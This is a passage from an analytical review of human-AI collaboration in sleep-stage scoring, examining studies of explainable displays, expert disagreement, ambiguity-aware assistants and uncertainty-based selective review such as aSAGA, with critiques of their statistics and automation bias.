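Higher agreement is valuable if technologists are applying the rules more consistently, but it can also mean that they are all accepting the same answer. Suppose the software scores an N2 epoch as N3. Without software, five of the nine technologists call it N2 and four call it N3, so 16 of the 36 possible pairs agree. If all nine accept the software's answer, all 36 pairs agree on the wrong stage. Since the technologists left most of the software's errors in place, some of the increase in agreement over scoring without software almost certainly came from accepting the same errors.

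The P value of .002 for isolated epochs is also weaker evidence than it looks, because each technologist belongs to eight of the 36 pairs. If one person starts following the software more closely, eight results change at once. Hwang and colleagues adjusted their accuracy tests for repeated results from the same person, but apparently not their agreement tests.

*Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, 2025) shows the same pattern more directly. Eight pathologists read 115 slides of throat biopsies with and without AI assistance. With assistance, agreement between them rose from a kappa of 0.62 to 0.74, and they identified invasive cancer more accurately. But in 19 readings the pathologist and the software missed the same cancer. These readings involved only six slides, and on four of them, pathologists had found the cancer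 when working unaided. The experiment could detect these shared errors because it compared each reading with an expert diagnosis as well as with the other pathologists' readings.

### How the technologists used the displays

Seven of the nine participants said the tool helped them review the software's scores. The boxes and highlights drew their attention to the parts of the epoch worth examining, and they could count slow-wave blocks instead of looking for each wave. Five used the alpha surface when they were unsure whether a drop in alpha was large enough to matter. Even a participant who disliked the tool found it useful for this.

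One technologist usually ignored sawtooth waves, a sign of REM, because eye movements are a more obvious sign. When the tool pointed out the waves, the technologist started paying attention to them again and accepted REM scores that they might otherwise have changed. This is the clearest example of an explanation supplying something the reviewer had missed, although Hwang and colleagues do not report how often the REM scores were correct.

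Another technologist noticed that the software confused sweat artefacts with slow waves. Sweat changes the electrical contact under an electrode and produces slow swings in the signal that can resemble deep sleep (N3). The technologist began checking the blocks in every epoch scored as N3, and rejected the score when they were on sweat artefacts. The blocks made the software's error easier to see. Checking them can't reveal N3 epochs that the software missed, because those epochs have no blocks.

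When technologists disagreed with the software, the explanations tended to make its answer look more reasonable. One technologist said that without the explanations they might have concluded that the software was inaccurate, but that "there were some convincing factors in the AI-generated predictions". The technologist then rechecked the recording to see whether their own reasoning was strong enough to justify a change. Hwang and colleagues count this as an improvement in trust. Rechecking is sensible when the software may be right, but the same explanation can lead a technologist to drop a correct objection. Hwang and colleagues similarly say in their discussion that the explanations were convincing but failed to reveal ambiguous scores.

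Other medical studies have had mixed results too. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 clinicians each. Of the 13 that measured whether explanations improved performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice.

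The timing of the software's help may also matter. The Korean technologists saw the software's answer from the start, whereas *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) also tests giving assistance only after scorers have made a first pass on their own.

### Why less experienced technologists might gain more

Hwang and colleagues had expected the less experienced technologists to benefit more. They based this on a model by Rasmussen (1983), which distinguishes skilled, almost automatic actions from consciously applying rules. A senior technologist may recognise N2 at a glance and find the boxes distracting, while a novice has to search for spindles, so marking them saves work.

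Hwang and colleagues do not report the seniors' accuracy separately, but it can be estimated. If all nine technologists count equally in the averages, the five seniors' accuracy fell from about 63.0 without explanations to 61.9 with them. That is consistent with distraction, though a drop of one point among five people is weak evidence. Hwang and colleagues also did not test directly whether the two groups responded differently, and a P value of .05 in one group and .09 in everyone together does not establish a difference.

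The interviews support the account only in part. Two seniors said the tool was unhelpful. One scored quickly out of habit and preferred to look only at the EEG, as Hwang and colleagues would predict. The other was strict about slow waves and thought the software marked too many. A careful novice could also have made this complaint about the detector's threshold. Hwang and colleagues suggest letting each user adjust the sensitivity.

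Alternatively, novices may be easier to persuade. The software was right on 69% of the test epochs, so a novice who became more willing to accept its answers could score higher without reading the EEG any better. Radiology provides some evidence that experience matters in this way. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers judged brain scans on which the software had marked aneurysms that were not there. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as unremarkable when working alone, but only 23% when they saw the false marks. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable in both conditions. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues found that less experienced pathologists followed the software into its more serious errors, even though it had labelled those answers as low-confidence.

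With explanations, novices noticed slightly more errors on average, and the share they revised correctly rose from 12.90% to 16.67%. If persuasion explained the Korean result, they should have caught fewer. However, the effect size for the share revised correctly is −1.0, which contradicts the averages because it means that every novice did worse. All four improved if the minus sign is a mistake, but all four got worse if the averages are in the wrong order. Even if all four improved, the evidence would be modest, since four people who are each equally likely to go up or down will all go up one time in sixteen.

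Jackson and colleagues' review gives the novice account some support, but mostly for AI advice in general. Nine studies found similar gains for experts and non-experts, six found larger gains for non-experts, and two found larger gains for experts. One study of explanations in particular found that they helped experts but not others when the software was uncertain, the opposite of what Hwang and colleagues expected. To tell which account is right for sleep staging, researchers would need to count how often each group changes correct scores and how often it leaves wrong ones unchanged.

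### Scoring time and whole nights

Hwang and colleagues did not measure how long the technologists took. Several participants said the displays reduced the work of searching an epoch, so the tool may save time, but reading the displays also takes time. Holm and colleagues point out that most research on automated scoring concentrates on the software's accuracy and neglects its effect on technologists' accuracy and speed.

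An experiment without explanations suggests how little time reviewers have to spare for them. In *Computer-assisted analysis of polysomnographic recordings improves inter-scorer associated agreement and scoring times*, Alvarez-Estevez and Rijsman (2022) had 12 technologists from one Dutch centre stage five full nights by hand and, at least four months later, correct the software's stages for the same nights. The median time fell from 32.6 to 24.5 minutes, and agreement between technologists (kappa) rose from 0.76 to 0.80. Alvarez-Estevez and Rijsman did not check whether the corrected scores were more accurate, so some of the added agreement could be on shared mistakes.

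The eight minutes saved come to about half a second per epoch. Technologists would lose that saving if they averaged more than half a second per epoch on explanations, unless the explanations also helped them find waveforms faster. When scoring a full night, they could skip the explanations for easy epochs, most of which the Korean test left out by dropping stable segments. The software might also make more mistakes in another laboratory, because Hwang and colleagues trained and tested it on recordings from the same hospital.

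## An assistant that explains why an epoch is ambiguous

The Korean tool showed evidence for the stage the software had chosen, so a technologist could easily miss that another stage was just as plausible. A group at the University of Waterloo in Canada collected the reasons on each side for epochs on which technologists disagree, then simulated an assistant that shows a reviewer both. People who used it reviewed a larger share of the contentious cases, and how accurately they revised its labels depended on how relevant its arguments were.

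### Three technologists in one room

The 30 discussions mentioned earlier, all of which ended in a unanimous decision, came from the group's first sleep study, from 2018. Schaekermann and colleagues had three technologists at a Toronto hospital each score the same 1,920 epochs, half of them from people with Parkinson's disease, and the three disagreed on 29%. The researchers chose the 30 cases for discussion from places where scorers often differ, such as the last Wake epoch before sleep and the change from N2 to N3.

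They then analysed 17 of the discussions to find out why the technologists disagreed. The two most common causes were epochs that contained more than one stage, where the technologists argued over which was dominant, and different amplitude settings on their screens. A higher setting makes the same wave look taller, which matters for rules that depend on a wave's height, such as the one for N3.

In five of the 30 discussions, the disagreement came from other parts of the recording. In three of these, technologists said their score depended on how many times they had been through the recording, because they learn a patient's patterns as they go. In an illustration from the study, an expert dismisses an apparent spindle as "just that person's alpha". Three disputes, including one of those cases, disappeared once the technologists had settled a nearby earlier epoch. For example, if two technologists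 disagree about the K-complex that would start N2, they may disagree about every epoch until the next change of stage.

The unanimous decisions may make these disputes look easier to resolve than they were. The final decisions agreed with one technologist's original scores at a kappa of 0.63, with another's at 0.50 and with the third's at 0.02, which is no better than chance. The third technologist may have been wrong about these epochs. But the researchers report that discussion in the in-person session that led to their next study sometimes favoured the most dominant person or the one who seemed most expert, so they kept participants anonymous in that study.

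### Thirty-six technologists give written reasons

Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication*, recruited 36 technologists, most of them in the United States, and divided them into 12 panels of three, each of which scored one full night. The nights came from three healthy people, three with Parkinson's disease, three with Alzheimer's disease and three with sleep apnea. Members of the same panel disagreed on 4,543 of the 10,349 epochs, or 44%.

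The members of each panel then took turns going through its disputed epochs. They saw the others' scores and reasons under pseudonyms, and had to give their own reasons before saving a score. *Capturing Expert Arguments from Medical Adjudication Discussions in a Machine-readable Format* (Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues, 2019) describes the form they used to give these reasons. The researchers had rewritten the AASM manual as 36 if-then rules with 52 separate conditions. Technologists cited at least one rule and marked each of its conditions "No", "Unlikely", "Likely" or "Yes". They could also add a comment in their own words.

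The form records exactly what two people disagree about, which a vote for N1 or N2 does not. In a pilot with 18 technologists, those who cited spindles or K-complexes were more likely to change their score in that round than those who cited low-voltage mixed activity or arousals. This may be because a spindle is distinct enough to point out to someone else, while each person has to judge low-voltage background activity for themselves. If so, pointing to evidence will work better for some stages than for others.

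After each panel member had taken a turn, 1,667 disputes remained, 37% of the original number. All three members agreed on 84% of epochs, up from 56%.

### Which disputes discussion could settle

The researchers used logistic regression to estimate which factors made a dispute more likely, and which made it likely to remain unresolved after discussion. Each factor has a coefficient $\beta$, and the factor multiplies the odds by $e^{\beta}$, the odds ratio. For panels that mixed technologists with more and less than five years' experience, the coefficient for an initial dispute was 0.69, so their odds of one were about twice as high. If a panel with matched experience disputed 40% of its epochs, a mixed panel would dispute about 57%.

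The table gives odds ratios calculated from the published coefficients. A dash means that the effect was not statistically significant.

| Factor | Initial dispute | Dispute left unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| Panel mixes experience levels | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Panel members work in different places | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Only some members hold the main US credential | – | 0.4 |
| Only some members turned on a frequency filter | 1.7 | 2.3 |
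| Only some members adjusted the amplitude scale | 1.2 | – |
| Parkinson's disease, compared with healthy | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Alzheimer's disease, compared with healthy | 1.3 | – |
| Sleep apnea, compared with healthy | – | 0.6 |
| EEG contains a wide mix of frequencies | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Main EEG frequency changes during the epoch | – | 1.7 |

The amplitude result fits the earlier in-person session, where adjusting the display sometimes ended an argument immediately. Different settings caused disputes, but the technologists could resolve them. Frequency changes within an epoch didn't add disputes at the start, but they made existing ones harder to settle. In many of these epochs, the patient is probably passing from one sleep stage to another. The 2018 study suggested that this transition can take minutes and that different parts of the brain can be in different states at once, so forcing the epoch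 into one stage creates some of the ambiguity.

The figures for experience, workplace, credentials and disease are much less certain than the others. Each of these factors was the same for every epoch a panel scored, so the figures are based on 12 panels, and the comparison of Parkinson's disease with healthy sleep is based on three nights of each. The regression appears to treat the 10,349 epochs as independent observations, which would make these figures look far more precise than they are.

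Disagreements over individual features had the largest effects. When some panel members cited slow waves and others did not, the odds that the dispute would go unresolved were about 167 times as high. The odds ratio was 8.7 for low-voltage mixed activity, 5.3 for alpha, and between 3 and 4 for spindles and K-complexes. Schaekermann and colleagues conclude that reasons about individual features best explain persistent disagreement and show where the guidelines are ambiguous.

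That conclusion is plausible, but the measure itself produces part of the effect. A technologist who scores N3 has to cite a rule about slow waves, and one who scores N2 will usually cite something else. Two technologists who settle on different stages will therefore almost always have cited different features, whatever caused them to disagree. The data still show which features technologists continue to disagree about, and an assistant needs that information to explain why an epoch is ambiguous.

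Poor signals add to the ambiguity. *Overview of the hypnodensity approach to scoring sleep* lists electrode placement, interference and artefacts as sources of uncertainty, along with age, drugs and illness. It separates these from uncertainty due to a lack of knowledge. A reviewer can reduce the second kind by looking at more of the recording, but this won't recover a signal that the electrode failed to pick up.

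### The effect on REM sleep

Discussion also significantly reduced the share of sleep scored as REM (P<.05), a number that physicians use. The changes ranged from a drop of 7.5 percentage points to a rise of 1.4. For someone who slept six hours, 7.5 points is 27 minutes, or 54 epochs. Diagnosing REM sleep behaviour disorder, which often precedes Parkinson's disease, depends on scoring REM correctly.

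The technologists rated the hypnogram they had discussed as more trustworthy than their own first attempt. But there was no independent answer to compare it with, so we can't tell from the study whether the lower REM figures were more accurate. Some participants also remained unconvinced by their colleagues. "Sometimes I still disagreed," one wrote. "Other times I changed my perspective." Another thought "truly subjective cases" should be recognised as such, without forcing a consensus.

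### Two simulated assistants

The researchers had suggested that a model trained on these structured reasons could identify ambiguous cases and explain them by citing the disputed rules or evidence. *Ambiguity-aware AI Assistants for Medical Data Analysis* (Schaekermann, 2020) tested whether such a model would be useful before anyone had built one. The experiment compared two assistants for labelling medical time series, a type of data that includes sleep recordings. Both gave a label and a numerical estimate of uncertainty. The "ambiguity-aware" assistant also highlighted cases on which experts were likely to disagree and presented arguments for the conflicting labels.

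In the 2019 work on machine-readable arguments, two experts scored the same epoch differently. One scored it as Wake, citing the rule that an epoch without alpha is Wake if the person is blinking. The other scored it as N1, citing the rule that, in patients who generate alpha, an epoch is N1 if low-voltage mixed activity replaces alpha for more than half of it. The table shows what each type of assistant could display for this epoch, with made-up probabilities.

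| | Conventional | Ambiguity-aware |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested stage | N1 | N1 |
| Probabilities | N1 0.50, Wake 0.42 | N1 0.50, Wake 0.42 |
| Warning | None | Experts are likely to disagree |
| Argument for Wake | None | Alpha is absent, and eye blinks are likely present |
| Argument for N1 | None | The patient likely generates alpha, and low-voltage activity has replaced it for more than half the epoch |

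With the conventional assistant, the technologist knows that the choice is close but has to work out why. Most technologists would probably start by checking alpha, which wouldn't help in this epoch because both experts agreed that alpha was gone. The Korean tool would have the same problem, because its alpha surface would be flat, which looks like support for N1, and none of its displays mark blinks.

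After reading the two arguments, the technologist can look at the eye channels instead. If the deflections there are blinks, the argument for Wake holds, and the technologist has to judge whether Wake or N1 fills more of the epoch. If they are the slow, rolling eye movements of someone falling asleep, it fails. The technologist can then check a stretch when the patient was awake with closed eyes to see whether this patient produces alpha. If so, the epoch is N1. If not, the rule that the second expert cited does not apply, and the technologist has to rely on other signs of N1. Technologists in the 2018 study said they sometimes learned this kind of detail about a patient only towards the end of a recording.

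### What the experiment found

Experts reviewed a significantly larger proportion of contentious cases with the ambiguity-aware assistant. Both assistants gave numerical uncertainty, so the numbers alone don't explain the increase. It could have come from the highlighting, the arguments or both, since the same assistant provided them together. A plain warning such as "experts often disagree here" might have led people to open about as many cases, and would take far less time to read.

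The second result is better evidence for the arguments themselves. All the arguments came from the guidelines, but experts had chosen some to fit the case and others were random. The relevance of the arguments affected the experts' accuracy when they revised the assistant's labels. For the epoch above, a random argument might be about spindles, and the technologist could end up looking for something that doesn't help decide between Wake and N1. Comparing relevant arguments with random ones is a stronger test than Hwang and colleagues' comparison of an explanation with none, because any explanation can make people slow down or feel more confident.

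Schaekermann simulated the ambiguity-aware assistant using real expert discussions, so no program had to work out which cases were contentious or what the arguments were. This was a sensible way to test whether the idea was worth pursuing, but it gave the assistant better information than working software would have. Software would sometimes warn about clear epochs, miss ambiguous ones and attach arguments that don't apply. The result for random arguments suggests that such mistakes would make the assistant less useful.

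*Human-AI Interaction in the Presence of Ambiguity* (Schaekermann, 2020), the doctoral thesis that includes this work, concludes that an ambiguity-aware assistant can help people triage and trust automated labels. The claim about triage follows fairly directly from the review result. More trust helps only if people trust the right labels, and several of the Korean technologists' comments suggest how easily a good-looking explanation can increase trust in a wrong one. Showing an argument for the other stage should protect somewhat against this, since the reviewer always sees a reason to reject the suggested label.

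Related evidence comes from medical images. Schaekermann, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *Expert Discussions Improve Comprehension of Difficult Cases in Medical Image Assessment*, used two kinds of feedback to train people who label images: marking their wrong answers on difficult cases, and showing them experts' discussions of those cases. In the thesis's controlled experiment, ten medical generalists understood difficult cases better and diagnosed them more accurately when they could read specialists' discussions. The group was small, and a trainee can spend far longer on a case than a technologist can spend on an epoch.

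Reading time would limit how many epochs an assistant could attach arguments to. If it attached them to 44% of a 960-epoch night, the share that the 12 panels disputed, a technologist who spent five seconds on each would need an extra 35 minutes. Limiting them to the 16% of epochs that stayed in dispute after discussion would reduce this to about 13 minutes, but arguments had already failed to produce agreement on those epochs. Arguments would probably be more useful for the disputes that discussion did resolve, where a colleague's reason was sometimes enough to change a score. For the rest, it may be more honest to record only that the epoch is ambiguous.

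### Generating the reasons automatically

Software can already find contentious epochs reasonably well. *SLEEPYLAND* (2025) ran several staging models on the same recordings and compared their outputs with those of human scorers. Where the scorers disagreed, the models disagreed more with each other, and their combined probabilities were spread more evenly across sleep stages. Using both signs together improved the prediction of human disagreement. This would tell a reviewer which epochs to check, but the reviewer would still have to work out why they are ambiguous.

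*Position Paper* (2025) describes this as a general gap in medical AI: methods for estimating uncertainty produce confidence measures without intuitive explanations, and methods for explaining predictions were developed separately. It proposes a research programme to combine the two but does not present a tested tool.

Conflict within the model could help explain why an epoch is ambiguous. *A Conflict-aware Evidential Framework for Reliable Sleep Stage Classification* (2026) uses four neural networks, each working from a different view of the recording, and combines their answers while allowing for conflict between them. According to the paper, epochs at a change of stage often contain features of several stages. The system uses the conflict to reach a more accurate single answer. The conflict could also help a reviewer see why the epoch is ambiguous if the views correspond to something a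 technologist recognises, for instance if one supports Wake because of the eye movements while another supports N1 because of the EEG.

*LLM-Assisted Label Noise Correction for EEG-Based Sleep Stage Classification* (2026) comes closest to explaining in words why an epoch is ambiguous. It uses a large language model to compare an epoch's stage label with measurements of its EEG frequencies, classify the label as reliable or suspicious, and give a reason. The purpose is to clean up training data, so the reasons address whether a label is wrong rather than make a case for two stages. Delta power, the strength of the slow waves, appeared in 74.5% of the reasons for suspicion, REM in 46.4%, and sigma activity, which covers the frequency range of spindles, in 39.3%.

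These counts show that the language model uses the vocabulary of sleep scoring, which is easy for such a model, but they are weak evidence that a given reason fits its epoch. The reasons for calling a label reliable look formulaic, since 91.5% of them contain the word "consistent". Frequency measurements are also a poor basis for settling some disputes. They can show that an epoch has a lot of slow activity, but a technologist deciding between N2 and N3 needs to know which waves are tall enough and how many seconds they fill. The paper says that independent experts still need to judge whether the reasoning is clinically valid. That evaluation could reuse the 2020 comparison, giving some reviewers the model's reason for the epoch on the screen and others a reason it wrote for a different epoch.

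## Marking uncertain stretches for review: the grey-area system

Sleep-staging software can mark the epochs where it is least certain so that the technologist can skip the rest. Liang, Shih and colleagues proposed this for a rule-based program in *Development of a human-computer collaborative sleep scoring system for polysomnography recordings* (2019), with experts rescoring only the epochs of low reliability. Newer systems calculate uncertainty from a neural network's probabilities. One of them, aSAGA (Automatic Sleep Analysis with Grey Areas), leaves gaps in the hypnogram where a technologist should look. In a small trial, it saved two experienced technologists about ten minutes a night, which required them to accept the unmarked epochs without checking them.

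### From five probabilities to one number

A common measure of uncertainty is Shannon entropy. Kang, DeYoung and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical uncertainty quantification to augment clinical decision support*, calculate it for each epoch as

$$S = -\sum_{i=1}^{5} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of stage $i$, and a stage with a probability of 0 adds nothing. The result is in bits. It is 0 when one stage has all the probability, 1 when two stages are equally likely and the other three are ruled out, and 2.32 when all five are equally likely.

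A clear epoch might have probabilities of 0.95 for N2, 0.03 for N1 and 0.02 for N3. Its entropy is 0.07 + 0.15 + 0.11 = 0.33 bits. The ambiguous epoch from the first section had probabilities of 0.05 for Wake, 0.10 for N1, 0.60 for N2 and 0.25 for N3, so its entropy is 0.22 + 0.33 + 0.44 + 0.50 = 1.49 bits. The automated score is N2 for both, but Kang and colleagues mark every epoch above 1 bit, so a technologist would review only the second. Several marked epochs in a row make a marked stretch.

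*SleepTransformer* divides the entropy by its maximum, which puts it on a scale from 0 to 1, and subtracts the result from 1 to get a confidence value. The clear epoch has a confidence of 0.86 and the ambiguous one 0.36.

### How much to review

Lowering the threshold for review catches more errors but gives the technologist more epochs to check. In tests of SleepTransformer on 78 healthy people, the least confident 20% of epochs contained about 65% of the errors, and the least confident 50% contained over 90%. The table applies these percentages to a hypothetical night with 960 epochs and 120 errors, assuming the technologist spends five to ten seconds on each epoch.

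| Epochs reviewed | Time | Errors among them | Errors left unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least confident 20% (192) | 16–32 min | 78 | 42 |
| Least confident 50% (480) | 40–80 min | At least 108 | At most 12 |
| All (960) | 80–160 min | 120 | 0 |

Two in five of the first 192 epochs are staged incorrectly, compared with only about one in ten of the next 288, so reviewing the second group takes much more time per error found. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the patient, since errors that are harmless in sleep apnea can matter in suspected narcolepsy.

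A laboratory can review a fixed share of every night or only the stretches where the software's uncertainty exceeds a fixed threshold. *aSAGA* (Rusanen, Jouan and colleagues, 2023) compares the two. With a fixed share, the workload is predictable, but the technologist misses errors on difficult nights and wastes time on easy ones. A fixed threshold adapts to the night, but the software may be less certain about recordings from unfamiliar equipment and mark far more of each one for review. With Kang and colleagues' 1-bit threshold, the software marked an average of 25% of the night for ten healthy people and 55% for ten people with sleep apnea. Selective review therefore saves less time on patients with sleep apnea, whom sleep laboratories see most often.

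### How aSAGA scores a recording

Rusanen and colleagues trained the network behind aSAGA on a central EEG channel from 710 recordings of people with suspected sleep apnea in Brisbane, then trained it further on an eye-movement channel. On a new recording, the network processes each EEG and eye channel separately and averages the resulting probabilities. This allows it to score home recordings, for which people attach a simplified set of electrodes to their own foreheads. It does not use chin muscle tone.

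Forehead signals are smaller than those from standard sites, so the program rescales every channel before scoring. *Retrospective validation of automatic sleep analysis with grey areas model*, the published version of the work, states that rescaling discards the absolute amplitude, which the N3 rule depends on. A technologist should therefore be wary of the program's N3 scores in people with unusually large or small slow waves.

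Rusanen and colleagues tested aSAGA on four sets of recordings, without retraining it for any of them.

| Recordings | Reference | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 laboratory nights, suspected apnea (Brisbane) | Manual scoring | 81% | 0.74 |
| 25 laboratory nights, healthy (France) | Majority of five technologists | 80% | 0.71 |
| 56 laboratory nights, apnea (Stanford) | Majority of five technologists | 82% | 0.74 |
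| 50 home nights (Norway and Iceland) | Majority of ten technologists | 83% | 0.75 |

The 83% figure for home nights excludes the roughly 10% of epochs that at least one of the ten technologists labelled uncertain, so it somewhat overstates performance. Individual technologists matched the majority on 69% to 91% of the remaining epochs. aSAGA's F1 score for N1 was only 0.30.

### Whether the marks match human disagreement

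On the 56 apnea nights, the least certain 40% of epochs contained over 80% of aSAGA's disagreements with the majority score. Rusanen and colleagues compared five ways of calculating uncertainty. Simple measures, such as the gap between the two highest probabilities, worked slightly better than entropy. This may be because entropy also depends on the probabilities of the third and fourth most likely stages, which have little to do with whether the first choice is right.

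They then tested whether aSAGA's grey areas coincide with those of the ten technologists who scored the home recordings. For this they used the coefficient of unalikeability:

$$U = 1 - \sum_{i=1}^{5} p_i^2$$

$p_i$ is either the software's probability for stage $i$ or the share of the ten technologists who chose that stage. $U$ is the chance that two labels drawn at random in those proportions differ. An epoch counted as grey if $U$ was above 0.6.

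By this definition, the median recording had 2.4% grey epochs according to the technologists and 10.3% according to aSAGA. The software marked 61% of the technologists' grey epochs where at least one technologist had recorded being unsure, and 54% of those where none had. That is far better than chance, since marking 10% of epochs at random would find about 10% of the grey ones, but the software still missed about two in five. These figures also mean that only about one in seven of aSAGA's marks fell on an epoch that was grey for the technologists. Rusanen and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar forehead signals made the software less certain.

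The definition of a grey area is also odd, because an epoch can't be grey unless a third stage has substantial support. If five technologists score an epoch as N2 and five as N3, $U$ is 1 − (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5, the highest value two stages alone can produce. This is probably why so few epochs were grey for the technologists, even though all ten agreed on only 48% of epochs. The ambiguous epoch with 1.49 bits of entropy has a $U$ of about 0.57, so it would not be grey either. The test therefore measures how well aSAGA finds confusion among three stages, and is a poor guide to how well it finds ordinary disputes between N2 and N3.

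### Three technologists use the grey areas

*An optimized framework for processing multicentric polysomnographic data incorporating expert human oversight* (Holm, Jouan and colleagues, 2024) describes a web platform that includes aSAGA, built for the Sleep Revolution, a research project with 24 European partners. Sleep centres upload three-night home recordings, and the platform separates the nights, scores them and marks the grey areas. Processing takes about six minutes per night of recording.

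The platform defines grey areas differently from the validation study. A clustering algorithm uses each epoch's five probabilities to sort epochs into groups on which technologists tend to agree and groups on which they don't. Its first setting left too many gaps in the hypnogram, so the researchers lowered the threshold to 0.73 on a technologist's advice. They did not test how other thresholds would affect speed or reliability.

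Two experienced technologists and one less experienced one each scored the same ten home nights. For five nights, they checked every epoch of a standard automated score. For the other five, they reviewed only the grey areas in aSAGA's score. Holm and colleagues call these conditions "without AI" and "with AI", but both began with an automated score, so the time saved is relative to checking every epoch of an automated score, not to scoring by hand.

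The first figure in each table cell is for checking every epoch, and the second is for reviewing only the grey areas. Kappa measures agreement with ten technologists who had scored the same nights earlier.

| Technologist | Minutes per night | Kappa, whole night | Kappa, grey areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, experienced | 30 → 21 | 0.87 → 0.86 | 0.76 → 0.73 |
| Second, experienced | 37 → 26 | 0.72 → 0.85 | 0.48 → 0.65 |
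| Third, less experienced | 111 → 46 | 0.84 → 0.80 | 0.60 → 0.77 |

Holm and colleagues compare the two experienced technologists with each other on the same nights, which gives savings of 16 and 4 minutes. The figures differ partly because the first technologist worked faster. The two had opposite halves of the ten nights, so averaging the comparisons cancels out differences in speed and difficulty. The average saving is ten minutes, or about 30%.

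The third technologist's 65-minute saving is much less certain, because it compares one person's times on different nights. Four of this technologist's five grey-area nights were the last four on the list. If the technologist worked through the list in order, practice could explain part of the saving.

Holm and colleagues report that agreement with the earlier scores rose by as much as 0.17 within the grey areas. Over the whole night, it rose for one technologist, barely changed for another and fell for the third, even though the third technologist's agreement improved within the grey areas. This could happen if aSAGA made mistakes in epochs it did not mark. Holm and colleagues suggest instead that these nights may have been harder to score. With five nights in each condition, either explanation is plausible.

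In interviews afterwards, all three technologists said that grey areas fitted easily into their work but wanted more accurate staging. The first had expected to save time but concluded that "the algorithm is not good enough." The second thought it might already agree with human scorers about as well as they agree with each other. The wish for more accuracy makes sense because technologists who skip most of the night have to trust the software's staging there, whereas mediocre software is tolerable if they check every epoch.

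Two of the three technologists worried that the software's suggestions affected their judgement. "Maybe I had an unconscious bias to lean toward the [suggested sleep stage]," the third technologist said. If so, some of the higher agreement in the grey areas may have come from following aSAGA's suggestions. This technologist also wanted to see "the percentage of the prediction or something like that", which the software already calculates.

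### When the reviewer does not fix the marked epochs

Kang and colleagues avoided the problem of suggestions by showing their reviewer the marked epochs without a suggested stage. Their software scored 20 nights from a single EEG channel, and one technologist reviewed the marked epochs using all the signals. The review took an average of 27 minutes a night, 60% less than a full manual review. That is just under six seconds per marked epoch, close to the pace one of the Korean technologists described.

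The researchers report in their abstract that the method can improve kappa by an average of 0.28. That figure assumes a perfect reviewer. They replaced every marked epoch with the stage from the original manual score, which raised the average kappa from 0.55 to 0.83. When the technologist reviewed the epochs, the average was 0.54, slightly lower than with no review. Kappa rose on eleven nights, stayed the same on two and fell on seven. On one night from a patient with severe apnea, it dropped from 0.55 to 0.15. Excluding that night would have raised the average after review only to 0.56.

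The technologist may not have been wrong so often, since two people are most likely to disagree on the marked epochs. Kang and colleagues then limited the review to uncertain epochs where the choice of stage mattered clinically, such as REM or N3, and the average kappa rose to 0.64. This is a sensible use of a technologist's time, but it needs testing on new recordings because the researchers chose the limit after seeing the first results.

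In *Bridging AI and Clinical Practice*, Bechny, Monachino and colleagues used a much larger set of 8,832 recordings from a hospital in Bern. They added a second network to U-Sleep, an existing staging model, to estimate how likely each of the model's scores was to match the physician's. A physician would have to examine fewer than 29% of epochs, or about 280 in a night of 960, to reach a kappa of 0.90.

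Two senior physicians, whose scoring the networks had never seen, scored nearly half of the recordings. This was a good test of whether the method works for a new reviewer, who may interpret the manual differently. However, the physicians did this scoring over the previous two decades, so the 29% appears to assume that a reviewer would restore exactly the original stage. Kang and colleagues' results show how much can be lost when a real person does the review.

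### Discarding uncertain REM sleep

In some cases, the physician can do without the uncertain epochs, so nobody needs to review them. To diagnose REM sleep behaviour disorder, a physician looks for muscle activity during REM, when the muscles should be slack. Five minutes of REM is considered enough for this, so a smaller amount of reliable REM is better than a larger amount that includes other stages.

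*Fully-automated sleep staging for Parkinson’s disease and isolated REM sleep behavior disorder* (2026) tested REM probability thresholds with U-Sleep on recordings from two research centres. Without a threshold, 85.3% of the epochs that the software scored as REM were also scored as REM manually. This percentage, called precision, rose to 95.6% when only epochs with a REM probability of at least 0.8 were kept. Those epochs included 89% of all manually scored REM, and 323 participants kept at least five minutes of REM, while 13 did not. At a threshold of 0.9, precision was 98% and 86% of manually scored REM was kept.

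These results are more convincing than the estimates for selective review because they don't depend on what a reviewer would do. But the discarded epochs may differ from the rest in a way that affects the diagnosis. The software was less certain about epochs with arousals, and movement during REM is part of the disorder. If it also tended to discard REM with a lot of movement, the remaining REM would look too normal. The researchers say a direct comparison with REM selected by experts is still needed.

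Confidence can also help a laboratory decide which nights to check first. In the same study, each additional percentage point of average confidence was associated with a 0.011 increase in kappa. Average confidence explained 40% of the variation between nights, which is too little to certify that any one recording was staged correctly.

### Where to look, but not why

A grey area doesn't show why the staging is uncertain, and aSAGA's averaging makes the reason harder to recover. If an EEG channel gives N1 a probability of 0.9 and REM 0.1, and an eye channel gives the reverse, each stage averages 0.5. The averages are the same if both channels give each stage 0.5, but then neither channel has clear evidence. In the first case, the technologist should compare the EEG with the eye movements, and in the second, it may be better to look at neighbouring epochs. *Retrospective validation* acknowledges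 that aSAGA doesn't separate uncertainty caused by poor signals from uncertainty caused by disagreement among the people who scored its training data. Showing each channel's probabilities would be a quick improvement, and they would be much faster to read than the written arguments in Schaekermann's assistant.

A more serious problem is that selective review can't correct errors the software makes with high confidence, because nobody looks at those epochs. On aSAGA's 56 apnea nights, marking the least certain 40% of epochs for review missed up to a fifth of the errors. Overall accuracy was 82%, so up to 6% of the unmarked epochs were wrong. In random pairs of one correctly and one incorrectly scored epoch, Bechny and colleagues' network assigned higher confidence to the incorrect one about one time in six or seven. In the Parkinson's study, about 4% of the epochs the software scored as REM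 with a probability of at least 0.8 were not REM in the manual scoring.

Those averages can hide much higher rates for particular stages. Kang and colleagues report the unmarked epochs by their stage in the manual score:

| Manual score | Share of unmarked epochs that the software scored differently |
|---|---|
| Wake | 13% |
| N1 | 40% |
| N2 | 10% |
| N3 | 35% |
| REM | 27% |

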